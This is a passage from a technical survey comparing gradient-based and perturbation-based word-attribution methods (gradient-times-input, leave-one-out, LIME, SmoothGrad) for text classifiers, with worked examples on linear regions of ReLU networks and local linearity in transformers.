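With both words present, the derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $1-z_2=0$, so the mask gradient, which is gradient-times-input, gives "best" a score of 0. Leave-one-out also gives it 0, and both methods give "unpredictable" a score of 0 too.

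A linear model fitted to all four masks with equal weights gives each word 0.5. Because the design is balanced, a word's fitted weight is the average output when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. For "best", these averages are 1 and 0.5. The full fit is $0.25 + 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$.

| "best" | "unpredictable" | Classifier output | First-order approximation at the intact text | Linear fit |
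|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The first-order approximation is exact for the intact review and when either word is removed alone, but it is off by 1 when both are removed. The linear fit is off by 0.25 in all four cases, including the intact review it is supposed to explain. Gradient-times-input can therefore match the effect of removing each word alone and still disagree with a surrogate.

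The score of 0.5 isn't peculiar to a two-word text. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, study a version of LIME that keeps each feature with probability one half. Without weights, the score of feature $j$ is

$$w_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

For "best" this is $2(1-0.75)=0.5$, however many irrelevant words surround it. The formula gives the effect of removing the feature, averaged over all subsets of the other features. Leave-one-out measures that effect only when every other feature is present.

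If the classifier needs both words, so that $f=z_1z_2$, the equally weighted fit again gives each word 0.5, while gradient-times-input and leave-one-out give 1. The surrogate's weights are therefore identical in two opposite situations, and only its intercept differs (0.25 if either word suffices, −0.25 if both are necessary). For text LIME, the weights separate the two cases somewhat. Applying Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas to a long text gives these scores for each of the two words:

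| Method | Either word suffices | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, $\nu = 0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LIME, default $\nu = 0.25$ | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A narrower kernel brings LIME closer to the other two methods because copies with few deletions then dominate the fit. But fewer copies have much influence, so the scores become noisier unless the user draws more copies.

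Weighting all perturbed texts equally can greatly reduce measured agreement. In the previous section's last example, with two redundant words and a minor third one, gradient-times-input and leave-one-out both gave 0, 0 and 0.1. A surrogate fitted with equal weights gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so Pearson's $r$ between its scores and the gradient scores is −1.

Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ran LIME on a similar case in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*. Their classifier returned 1 for any review that contained "good", or both "not" and "bad", and the review being explained contained all three words. Removing any one of them leaves the output at 1, so every leave-one-out score is zero. Averaged over 100 runs, LIME gave "good" the highest score and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal scores. LIME's scores therefore identify the words the rule uses,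 which single removals can't do here.

Integrated gradients comes closer to the surrogate than gradient-times-input does. Like the equally weighted fit, it gives each of two words 0.5 whether either word is enough or both are needed. Garreau and Mardaoui found a similar resemblance on images for models that respond smoothly to their inputs. But the two methods differ when the output requires four words to be present, where integrated gradients gives each word a quarter and the equally weighted fit gives each an eighth.

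### Gaussian noise instead of deleted words

In one setting, a gradient method and a LIME-like method provably converge to the same explanation, even for strongly non-linear models. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) compares SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME called C-LIME (continuous LIME). SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. C-LIME runs the model on such noisy copies and fits a linear model to the outputs.

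If the noisy copies $a$ come from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both explanations converge to

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big).$$

For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slopes in a least-squares regression. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, by which the average gradient of a function of a normally distributed input equals $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the function's covariance with the input.

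The one-feature function $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=1$ is a simple check. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the gradient $3a^2$ averaged over the perturbed inputs $a$ is $3(1+0.25)=3.75$, and the regression slope is also 3.75. This shared value differs from the gradient at the input, which is 3, but approaches it as the noise shrinks.

The theorem requires continuous features and the same normal distribution for both methods. It covers C-LIME, which drops LIME's weights and penalty term and fits only linear models. The two methods are equal in expected value, and Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on how many samples are enough to approximate that value. The bound for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad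 converged faster.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME for text, because LIME deletes words instead of adding Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise moves every entry of every word's vector a little, in all directions around the input, whereas deletion sets some vectors to zero, or removes them from the text, and leaves the others unchanged. In an embedding space with 300 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with the direction from a word's vector to zero, so noise mostly produces changes that deletion never makes. Stein's lemma also requires a function that is differentiable across the whole range of the noise, but LIME's mask takes only the values zero and one.

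The difference changes the words' scores in the two-word example. With noise added to the mask values around (1, 1), the average derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $\mathbb{E}[1-a_2]=0$ for any amount of noise. SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore both give each word 0, while the equally weighted LIME fit gives 0.5.

### Formulas for a one-layer attention classifier

Toy functions leave open how the methods compare on a real architecture. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive formulas for a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With a single attention head, its output is a weighted average over the tokens:

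$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t c_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_r e^{u_r}}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number the linear layers compute from token $t$'s embedding, and it is positive if the token raises the score of the "positive" class. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ grows with $u_t$, a score for how well the token matches the query of a special classification token. With several heads, the output is the average over heads.

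Differentiating this expression and multiplying by the token's embedding gives gradient-times-input:

$$a_t=\alpha_t c_t+\alpha_t u_t\,(c_t-f).$$

For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation for long texts and a wide kernel. Leaving out a constant factor, which affects neither rankings nor correlations, it is

$$w_t\approx \alpha_t c_t-\alpha_t^{\text{unk}}c_t^{\text{unk}}.$$

The quantities marked "unk" belong to the unknown-word token that replaces deleted words in this version of LIME. Both formulas start with $\alpha_t c_t$, the token's share of the output, so the methods agree when this term dominates. In the sentiment classifier example, gradient-times-input and LIME both gave "questionable" a strongly negative score, while the norms of the plain gradient could show only that the word mattered, not whether its effect was positive or negative.

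The other terms differ. The second term in the gradient formula arises because changing the embedding also changes the attention weights. It is zero if $u_t=0$ or if the token's value $c_t$ equals the output $f$. The second term in the LIME formula depends on the replacement token, so LIME's score is near zero if that token would contribute about as much as the original word. Changing the replacement token changes LIME's scores but not those of gradient-times-input.

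The LIME approximation has no counterpart to the factor $c_t-f$, which matters when a token is actually removed. If one token is removed from the weighted average and the remaining attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the output falls by exactly $\alpha_t(c_t-f)/(1-\alpha_t)$. For example, if a text has an output of 2 and a mildly positive word has $c_t=1$ and $\alpha_t=0.1$, removing that word raises the output to 2.11, because the other words are more positive on average. With $u_t=2$, gradient-times-input is −0.1, close to the true effect of −0.11, but the LIME formula would give a positive score if the replacement token contributed nothing. This may be a weakness of the approximation rather than of LIME, which runs the classifier on the altered texts and so includes any shift in attention.

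Lopardo and colleagues checked their LIME formula against the LIME software with default settings and found a close match on a negative review of 99 tokens. Over the whole test set, the average Euclidean distance between predicted and actual scores was 0.808. Their classifier has no ReLUs and only one layer, and they warn that approximation errors could build up in deeper networks.

### One account of both families

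Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe gradient and perturbation methods as versions of the same procedure. Each approximates the model $f$ with a linear model $g$ over some neighbourhood of the input $x$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\big].$$

The random variable $\xi$ determines which altered copies of the input count as its neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits $f$ on those copies by comparing either the two functions' outputs or their gradients.

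| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Output |
| Gradient-times-input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient |
| Leave-one-out | Input with one feature removed | Output |
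| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Input with random sets of features removed | Output |

Gradient-times-input and LIME differ in both neighbourhood and loss. SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ only in loss, but they give the same result under Gaussian noise.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear model. For the two-word classifier, every linear model has an error of at least 0.25 on at least one of the four masks. The first-order approximation has an error below 0.25 on three masks and well above it on the fourth. Which explanation is best therefore depends on the altered texts for which the user wants to predict the model's output.

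The gradient can also be the better choice for some neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues give the example of a sine function whose output is zero both when a feature is present and when it is absent. Leave-one-out and LIME give that feature a score of zero because they test only the two endpoints. Gradient-times-input gives it a non-zero score because the output changes in between. That change may be irrelevant to the user if words are either present or absent.

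Their experiments used tables of numbers, including a World Health Organization dataset on life expectancy with 20 features. For a neural network with three hidden layers, gradient-times-input gave similar explanations to integrated gradients, leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed a separate group. The first group best predicted the effect of setting features to zero, and the second best predicted the effect of Gaussian noise. Multiplying by the input mattered more than whether a method used gradients or perturbations, partly because the plain gradient doesn't estimate the effect of removing a feature even in a linear model, as the investment example showed.

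The account explains why the methods can disagree, but not how much they will on a given network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation gives no information about a complex model unless one assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. A similar assumption limits the gap between the two methods here. If the first-order approximation at the intact text is off by at most $\delta$ on every thinned copy, each score from an equally weighted surrogate differs from gradient-times-input by at most $2\delta$. A small error on single removals isn't enough, because the error must also be small on copies that have lost most of their words.

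## How close to linear are trained networks around an input?

ReLU networks are exactly linear over very short distances, and transformers are often nearly linear for small changes to their internal vectors. Removing a word is a much larger change, because it moves the input by the full length of the word's vector. There is far less evidence about linearity over that distance.

"Locally linear" can mean several things. A network is linear at a point if some linear function matches its output for that one input. It is linear in a neighbourhood if the same function also matches its output for every input within some distance, however small. Gradient-times-input needs a stronger condition to match leave-one-out reliably, because the first-order approximation has to stay accurate as a word's vector shrinks to zero. For gradient-times-input to match LIME, the approximation has to stay accurate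 when many words are missing at once.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU is active when its input is positive. If the set of active units is fixed, each unit multiplies its input by either one or zero, so the whole network is a chain of linear steps. The list of active and inactive units is called the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region.

Take a classifier with one number per word, two words and two ReLU units:

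$$f = \max(0,\;x_1+x_2-0.5)+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2+c).$$

At the input (1, 0.9) with $c=0$, the units receive 1.4 and 0.1. Both are active, so near this input $f = 2x_1-0.5$, and gradient-times-input assigns 2 to the first word and 0 to the second. Removing the second word leaves both units active and the output unchanged at 1.5, as the gradient predicts. Removing the first word switches the second unit off, and the output falls to 0.4, a drop of 1.1 instead of the predicted 2.

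With $c=1$, the gradient at this input is the same, but the second unit stays active when the first word is removed. The output falls from 2.5 to 0.5, exactly as the gradient predicts.

| | $c=0$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, first word | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, first word | 1.1 | 2 |
| Distance from the input to the nearest region boundary | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The gradient at an input contains no information about how far the linear region around that input extends. Every ReLU network is linear around almost every input simply because of its architecture, even when its linear regions are too small to matter.

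### How far the regions reach

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate the size of these regions. Inside a region, the input $z_j$ to each unit $j$ is a linear function of $x$, so each unit contributes one flat boundary, where $z_j=0$. The region is a convex polyhedron, and the distance to its nearest boundary is

$$r=\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert\nabla_x z_j\rVert}.$$

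Within this radius, the gradient provably stays the same. A small radius doesn't prove that the gradient fails for a particular removal, because the nearest boundary may lie in another direction. With $c=1$ above, removing the first word moves the input by 1, further than the radius of 0.78, without crossing a boundary. If every unit is in the same state before and after a word's vector is set to zero, the whole path lies in one region, because regions are convex, and gradient-times-input is exact for that removal.

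For an ordinary four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, the median radius was 0.0006, and each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, turning one white pixel black moves the image by more than 1,600 times the median radius.

Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. Their method, ROLL (robust local linearity), adds a penalty to the training objective for each unit:

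$$\lVert\nabla_x z_j\rVert^2 + C\max(0,\,1-|z_j|).$$

The first term keeps the unit's input from changing quickly, and the second keeps it away from zero, where the unit would switch. Both push the boundaries away from the training examples. The method was tested on digits and on a recurrent network that identifies which of nine speakers is speaking in recordings of Japanese vowels. Each recording is a sequence of 7 to 29 steps with 12 measurements per step.

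| Data and network | Training | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| | ROLL | 98% | 0.0092 |
| | ROLL | 97% | 0.0297 |
| Vowels, recurrent | Ordinary | 98% | 0.000061 |
| | ROLL | 98% | 0.000207 |
| | ROLL | 97% | 0.001249 |

The vowel result shows that the method works on sequences, but these sequences contain continuous measurements, not words. Even the enlarged regions are tiny.

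The radius took too much computation to find on an 18-layer image network, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between an image and its close neighbours. ROLL reduced the median change by only about 6%, whether they averaged over random neighbours or used the worst neighbour they found. Gradient change is a different measure from the radius, but this result gives little reason to expect the large gains on digits in bigger networks.

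A network can be nearly linear around an input even when the linear region containing that input is small. The region's radius is the distance at which exact linearity can end, and the error of a linear approximation may still be small beyond it. In a network with thousands of units, the path from an input to the version with a word removed may cross many region boundaries, but if each crossing changes the gradient only slightly, the output can still change almost linearly along the path.

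Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of boundaries instead of the distance to the nearest one. They add a little random noise to every unit's bias, take the expected amount of boundary inside a tiny ball around an input, and divide by the ball's volume. The average over the data is the network's local complexity, which is approximately

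$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\nabla_x z_j\rVert\;\rho_j\;\mathbf{1}_j\Big].$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the probability density of the noise putting unit $j$ exactly at its switching point, and $\mathbf{1}_j$ is 1 if a path of active units connects the unit to the output and 0 otherwise. A unit adds most when it is close to switching and its input changes quickly. The radius depends on the same two quantities, but this expression sums over all units.

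Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, a measure of how much its output changes over the data. They also reproduce an earlier finding that the number of linear regions near the training data drops late in training, as networks become more robust to small input changes designed to cause errors.

Networks that go through this drop in boundaries near the data can become almost piecewise constant, so fewer boundaries do not necessarily favour gradient-times-input. The problem of saturation returns, because the output is flat around most inputs and changes mainly in narrow zones that a removal may cross.

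### Is deleting a word a small change?

Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) argue in *LIPEx* that a simple surrogate should fit a ReLU text classifier well because the classifier is locally linear. LIPEx is a relative of LIME that explains all classes at once. It fits a linear function of the mask, followed by a softmax, to the classifier's outputs on 1,000 copies of a text with some words removed.

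They argue that a ReLU network is linear in some "possibly small" neighbourhood of almost every input, and that small perturbations of a text should stay within a small neighbourhood. If so, the classifier is a softmax of a linear function of the mask for many perturbed copies, which is the same form as the surrogate.

The statement about ReLU networks is correct, but applying it to deleted words needs evidence. Deleting even one word replaces a whole vector, and the argument includes no comparison of that vector's length with the size of the region. The digit network shows how large the mismatch can be. Many of the copies also lack several words. The published formula weights each copy by its cosine distance from the intact text, so a copy missing half its words counts more than ten times as much as one missing a single word out of 20.

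The argument also doesn't apply to BERT, the text classifier in their experiments. BERT uses a smooth activation function and attention, so it has no exactly linear regions.

The surrogate approximates BERT fairly well when one to five words are removed, but it gets worse as more are removed. When Zhu and colleagues removed the top word from newsgroup posts, the surrogate predicted the same new class as BERT for 90% of them. With the top five words removed, the figure was 70%. On short texts labelled with emotions, it fell from 89% to 74%. Even a good fit does not show that gradients would give the same weights, because the surrogate learned its weights from copies of the text with words removed, not from the gradient at the intact text.

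Zhu and colleagues also recomputed the explanations using only copies close to the original. As they tightened this limit, LIME's list of top words changed rapidly, while LIPEx's stayed largely stable. If BERT's probabilities were linear in the mask over the whole range, LIME's list should not depend on which copies it used. Some of LIME's instability may be sampling noise, because the tighter limits also left fewer copies. LIPEx's stability suggests that part of the curvature comes from the final softmax, which LIPEx models and LIME doesn't.

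### Neurons and layers in language models

Transformers lack exact linear regions, so the useful measurement is how large a change can be before the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate. Most such experiments change something inside the network instead of removing a word.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of single feed-forward neurons in seven models, from BERT to Llama2-70B. They gave the models prompts about facts, such as the capital of Japan, and recorded the probability of the correct answer as they shifted a neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction. They counted a neuron as linear if, for shifts of up to 2, the absolute Pearson correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95. By this test, 92% to 97% of sampled neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% in Qwen2.5-7B.

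A correlation of 0.95 still allows substantial curvature. Suppose a shift of $s$ changes a neuron's output by $s+0.3s^2$, in arbitrary units. Over shifts from −2 to 2, the correlation is about 0.95, so the neuron would count as linear. But a shift of −2 changes the output by −0.8, whereas extrapolating from the slope at zero gives −2.

The correlations also fell as the range of shifts grew. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga also shifted up to 4,096 neurons together, each by at most 0.5, and added up the predicted effects. The correlation between predicted and actual changes declined as they included more neurons, but remained at least 0.7. Larger shifts reduced it further. They explain this pattern with the first-order Taylor approximation, which is accurate for small changes and ignores interactions between neurons. In Llama2-7B, 4,096 neurons are about 1% of the feed-forward neurons, whereas removing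 a word can change activations throughout the network.

In the experiment, the gradient from an ordinary backward pass predicted the size of a neuron's effect well but often had the wrong sign, until the researchers multiplied it by the sign of the neuron's activation. A derivative must have the right sign for small enough shifts, so the mismatch may come from how the experiment defined a shift.

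Changing a token's whole vector is closer to removing a word. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) made such changes in GPT-2-style models by adding vectors to the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer. Their main prompt listed capital cities and ended with "The capital of Spain is", and they measured the logit of "Madrid" minus that of "London". They added vectors of increasing length at the last token in layer 7. Over the range they tested, the linear prediction was mostly off by less than 20% of its own size. The joint effect of two added vectors also matched the sum of their separate effects with an error mostly below 20%. Both errors grew for larger changes, and at some other tokens and layers the response was strongly non-linear.

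*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) tests whether a layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, stays similar from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the main output directions of these matrices was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept. These results support a linear approximation of one layer at a time, but a word's effect passes through every layer, so the errors can accumulate. The score also leaves out the Jacobian's weaker directions, which could still matter for a particular word.

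Evidence over longer distances is mixed. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, discussed earlier, the linear prediction was usually close for the most influential tokens, even when their vectors shrank to zero. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed one prompt's activations after the first layer into another's and found a much less linear pattern. The output hardly changed within large "stable regions" but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. A typical path crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the model's gates (units that control how much signal passes) changed sign along the way.

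These stable regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network, and most of the gates that switch inside them have little visible effect. But gradient-times-input works poorly in a flat region with a sharp edge, which is another case of saturation. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. However, following a path between two prompts may change the input much more than removing one word does, so the finding doesn't show how often removing a word crosses a boundary.

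### Exact rewritings at one input

Several papers rewrite a network's whole computation for one input as a linear map. This is straightforward for a ReLU network because a single input has a single activation pattern. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) writes the output as $Wx+b$, where $W$ is the ordinary Jacobian and $b$ collects the contributions of the network's biases. Like $W$, $b$ depends on which units are active.

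Summed over all features, gradient-times-input equals $Wx$ and leaves out $b$. This omission is large in deep image classifiers. For a ResNet-18 on a ten-class dataset, the full network was 92% accurate, $b$ alone was 88% accurate, and $Wx$ alone was 18% accurate. If removing a feature keeps the input inside the region, $b$ stays constant and does not affect the scores. If the removal switches units on or off, both $W$ and $b$ change, and gradient-times-input includes neither change.

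In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) obtains a linear map from a transformer by holding its non-linear parts fixed at the values they take for one input. For example, the activation function Swish is $x\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x=2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, so the frozen version is $0.88x$, which gives the correct output of 1.76. At $x=1$ the frozen version gives 0.88, but the true value is 0.73. Golden freezes attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers in the same way. The resulting map reproduced the output vectors of models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with a relative error of about one in a million. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not reproduce them.

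Despite the paper's title, Golden states that the linear map holds only at the input for which it was computed and can be very different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are always whole tokens and never points in between. The limit still matters a great deal for explanations, because deleting a word or replacing it with a mask token produces another discrete input, where the original map may not hold.

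Reproducing one output is also a weak requirement. Suppose two words each have the value 1 and the output is 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all reproduce it exactly, but they predict different outputs when the first word is removed. An exact rewriting fixes the sum of the words' scores, and the choice of what to freeze determines how that sum is divided among the words.

This choice can give a word the wrong sign, as it does in the one-layer attention classifier from the previous section. Removing a mildly positive word raised the output by 0.11, and gradient-times-input gave the word a score of −0.1, which predicts a rise of 0.1. With the attention weights frozen, the word's score is its attention weight times its value, $0.1\times1=0.1$. The frozen map reproduces the output better than gradient-times-input does, but it wrongly suggests that removing the word would lower the output.

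Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, build a similar map $T_X$ for a whole transformer $F$ and give a bound on its error when the input $X$ changes by $\epsilon$:

$$\lVert T_X(X+\epsilon)-F(X+\epsilon)\rVert \le \lVert T_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert+\lVert F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\rVert.$$

The last term is the change in output to be predicted. Predicting no change at all would give an error equal to that term, which is never larger than the bound. The inequality is correct, but it gives no reason to expect accurate predictions of the effect of removals.

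Atad and colleagues' experiments give better support. The researchers masked up to 30% of the tokens in film reviews, starting with those their map ranked highest, and measured how far BERT's final representation moved. It moved further than when they used rankings from eight methods that combine attention weights. The results were less clear for language models that predict the next token. The experiments compare only rankings, and they don't include gradient-times-input or leave-one-out scores.

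## How well do the scores agree on shallow and recurrent text classifiers?

Gradient scores and removal scores agree almost perfectly on shallow networks but only moderately on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. For recurrent networks, Kendall's tau between gradient and leave-one-out scores is roughly 0.5 to 0.6, estimated from published figures.

Researchers have often relied on this agreement to save computation. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) uses gradient-times-input to approximate leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar shortcut for newer networks.

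### Shallow networks

Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, trained a network with two hidden layers on IMDB film reviews. Its input was a bag of words, a list of ones and zeros showing which dictionary words occur in the review. The network classified 85.4% of the test reviews correctly.

Hechtlinger then averaged each word's gradient over the 25,000 test reviews and used these averages as fixed weights in a linear rule. The rule labelled a review positive if the weights of its words added up to more than zero. It gave the same label as the network for 24,907 reviews, or 99.6%.

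Hechtlinger didn't compute removal scores, but if the network is as close to linear as this result suggests, gradient-times-input and leave-one-out should rank the words in nearly the same order. However, matching labels is weaker evidence than matching outputs, because when a review is far from the class boundary, the rule and the network can assign the same label and still weight individual words differently.

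Ancona and colleagues measured the agreement more directly, also on IMDB reviews. Their shallow network turned each word into a vector of 32 numbers and passed the vectors through one hidden layer of 250 ReLUs. For each review and set size, they drew 100 random sets of words, replaced the vectors in each set with zeros and recorded how much the output fell. They then computed Pearson's $r$ between these falls and the summed scores of the words in each set. They used sets ranging from one word to about 80% of the text and averaged the results over about a thousand reviews.

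When each set contains one word, the test measures agreement with leave-one-out. On the shallow network, all the methods gave equivalent results, and $r$ was at its maximum for almost all set sizes. Gradient-times-input therefore matched leave-one-out almost perfectly, and its scores also predicted the effect of removing many words together. Ancona and colleagues conclude that each word contributed to the output independently of its context.

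### Gradients and LIME on newsgroup posts

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) compared gradients with LIME on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The network distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. It took the TF-IDF values of 5,000 words as input and had hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

Gradients and LIME gave similar weights to the words that LIME selected, and the signs matched closely. Both methods associated "church" and "service" with Christianity and "edu" with atheism. A gradient took 0.0005 seconds to compute, while a LIME explanation took 2.59 seconds, about 5,000 times as long. Ross and colleagues measured these times using unoptimised code on a laptop and offer them only to give a sense of scale.

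The comparison is weak evidence because Ross and colleagues judged the match by eye on individual posts and did not report a correlation coefficient. They also used the plain gradient, which doesn't estimate the effect of removing a word even in a linear model.

The matching signs do carry over to gradient-times-input, because TF-IDF values are never negative and multiplying by them can't reverse a sign. The multiplication would also remove an oddity that Ross and colleagues noticed in the plain gradient, which assigns weights to words that don't occur in the post. Those words' TF-IDF values are zero, so their gradient-times-input scores are zero too.

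On long posts, LIME gave weights to far fewer words than the gradient did, partly because the user sets the number of words in advance. Ross and colleagues also suggest that LIME probably never deletes some of the words in a long post, but the standard text version described earlier deletes each word in about 2,500 of 5,000 copies.

When words are represented as embeddings, the plain gradient can highlight a word only because of its neighbours. Hechtlinger also trained a convolutional network, which applied 250 filters to every run of three words and kept each filter's strongest response. The network reached 89.2% accuracy. In the phrase "ape was outstanding", "ape" had the largest gradient, although "outstanding" is the more obvious sign of a positive review.

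This can happen because, in this network, the gradient at a position depends on the weights of the filters that responded most strongly there, not directly on the word's vector. If another word replaced "ape" and the same filters still responded most strongly at that position, the gradient would keep the same direction, and its length would change only by a factor common to the whole text. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding makes the score depend directly on the word again.

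### Deleting the top words

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) tested explanations by deleting words instead of judging them by eye. The classifiers were networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs, trained on film reviews and on the same two newsgroup topics that Ross and colleagues used. Nguyen deleted words in the order given by each method and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability over the first ten deletions, as well as the share of words that had to be deleted before the predicted class changed.

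| Ranking | Fall in probability, newsgroups | Words deleted before class changes, newsgroups | Fall in probability, films | Words deleted before class changes, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with sign | 0.142 | 22% | 0.244 | 6.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.142 | 27% | 0.244 | 6.4% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.139 | 26% | 0.243 | 6.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.128 | 53% | 0.213 | 20% |
| Random | 0.011 | 89% | 0.008 | 68% |

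The gradient and leave-one-out were nearly tied on film reviews. On newsgroup posts, their top ten words had the same effect, but the gradient needed fewer deletions to change the class, and the difference was statistically significant. Identical rankings would have needed the same number, so the two rankings differ, probably mostly below the top ten.

The gradient did better than leave-one-out at a deletion test, even though leave-one-out scores words by deleting them one at a time. This may be because the effect of removing a word can change once many others are gone.

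Two methods can do equally well on this test even if they rank different words highest, because different words can have similar effects. Nguyen didn't correlate the rankings directly. The choice of method made little difference to readers, though. Crowdworkers saw texts with the top words highlighted and guessed the network's prediction. On newsgroup posts, they were right 79% of the time with the gradient and 74% with leave-one-out. On film reviews, the figures were 85% and 87%.

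LIME's errors can also lower its agreement with gradients. Nguyen ran the same test on logistic regression, where every word's contribution is known exactly. On newsgroup posts, deleting words in the correct order lowered the probability by 0.234 on average. LIME's order lowered it by 0.186 with 500 copies and by 0.213 with 5,000. LIME's ranking was therefore imperfect even with a linear logit, partly because it used too few copies.

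### What gates do to the scores

Most of the recurrent classifiers in these studies are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, carrying a vector from each word to the next. At each step, it multiplies parts of this vector by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes. The gates depend on the words, so one word can change the effect of another.

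Suppose one word controls a gate and another supplies the information that passes through it:

$$f = \sigma(4x_1)\,x_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and both inputs are 1. The gate is almost fully open, at 0.98. Gradient-times-input and leave-one-out both give the second word 0.98, since the output is linear in $x_2$. Removing the first word lowers the gate to 0.5 and the output by 0.48, but its gradient-times-input score is only 0.07 because the sigmoid is nearly flat at that point. Gradient-times-input can thus miss a word whose main role is to let another word's information through.

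Ancona and colleagues ran their IMDB test on an LSTM with 64 units as well. It had the same accuracy as their shallow network, 87.3%, but the methods no longer coincided. DeepLIFT, which closely matched integrated gradients on simpler models, failed to produce meaningful results. They attribute this to the gates, and illustrate the problem with the function

$$h = \max(0,\,x_1-1)\cdot\max(0,\,x_2).$$

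For example, the output is 4 at (3, 2) and 0 when both inputs are 0. In this formulation, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to the correct total of 4.

DeepLIFT still agrees with leave-one-out in this example, since removing either input alone lowers the output by 4, whereas gradient-times-input gives 6 and 4. In all of their experiments, Ancona and colleagues found that leave-one-out predicted the effect of removing a set of words less well as the set grew. The example shows that such poor predictions for large sets are compatible with perfect agreement on single removals.

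The problem with gates may also help explain why Jukić and colleagues found a low tau between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on a recurrent network.

### Leave-one-out on recurrent networks with attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) made the broadest comparison of gradients with leave-one-out on recurrent networks in *Attention is not Explanation*, a study of whether attention weights show which words mattered for a prediction. They trained bidirectional LSTMs, which read each text in both directions, and added an attention layer that takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors. Their 12 datasets included film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, news articles and hospital discharge summaries.

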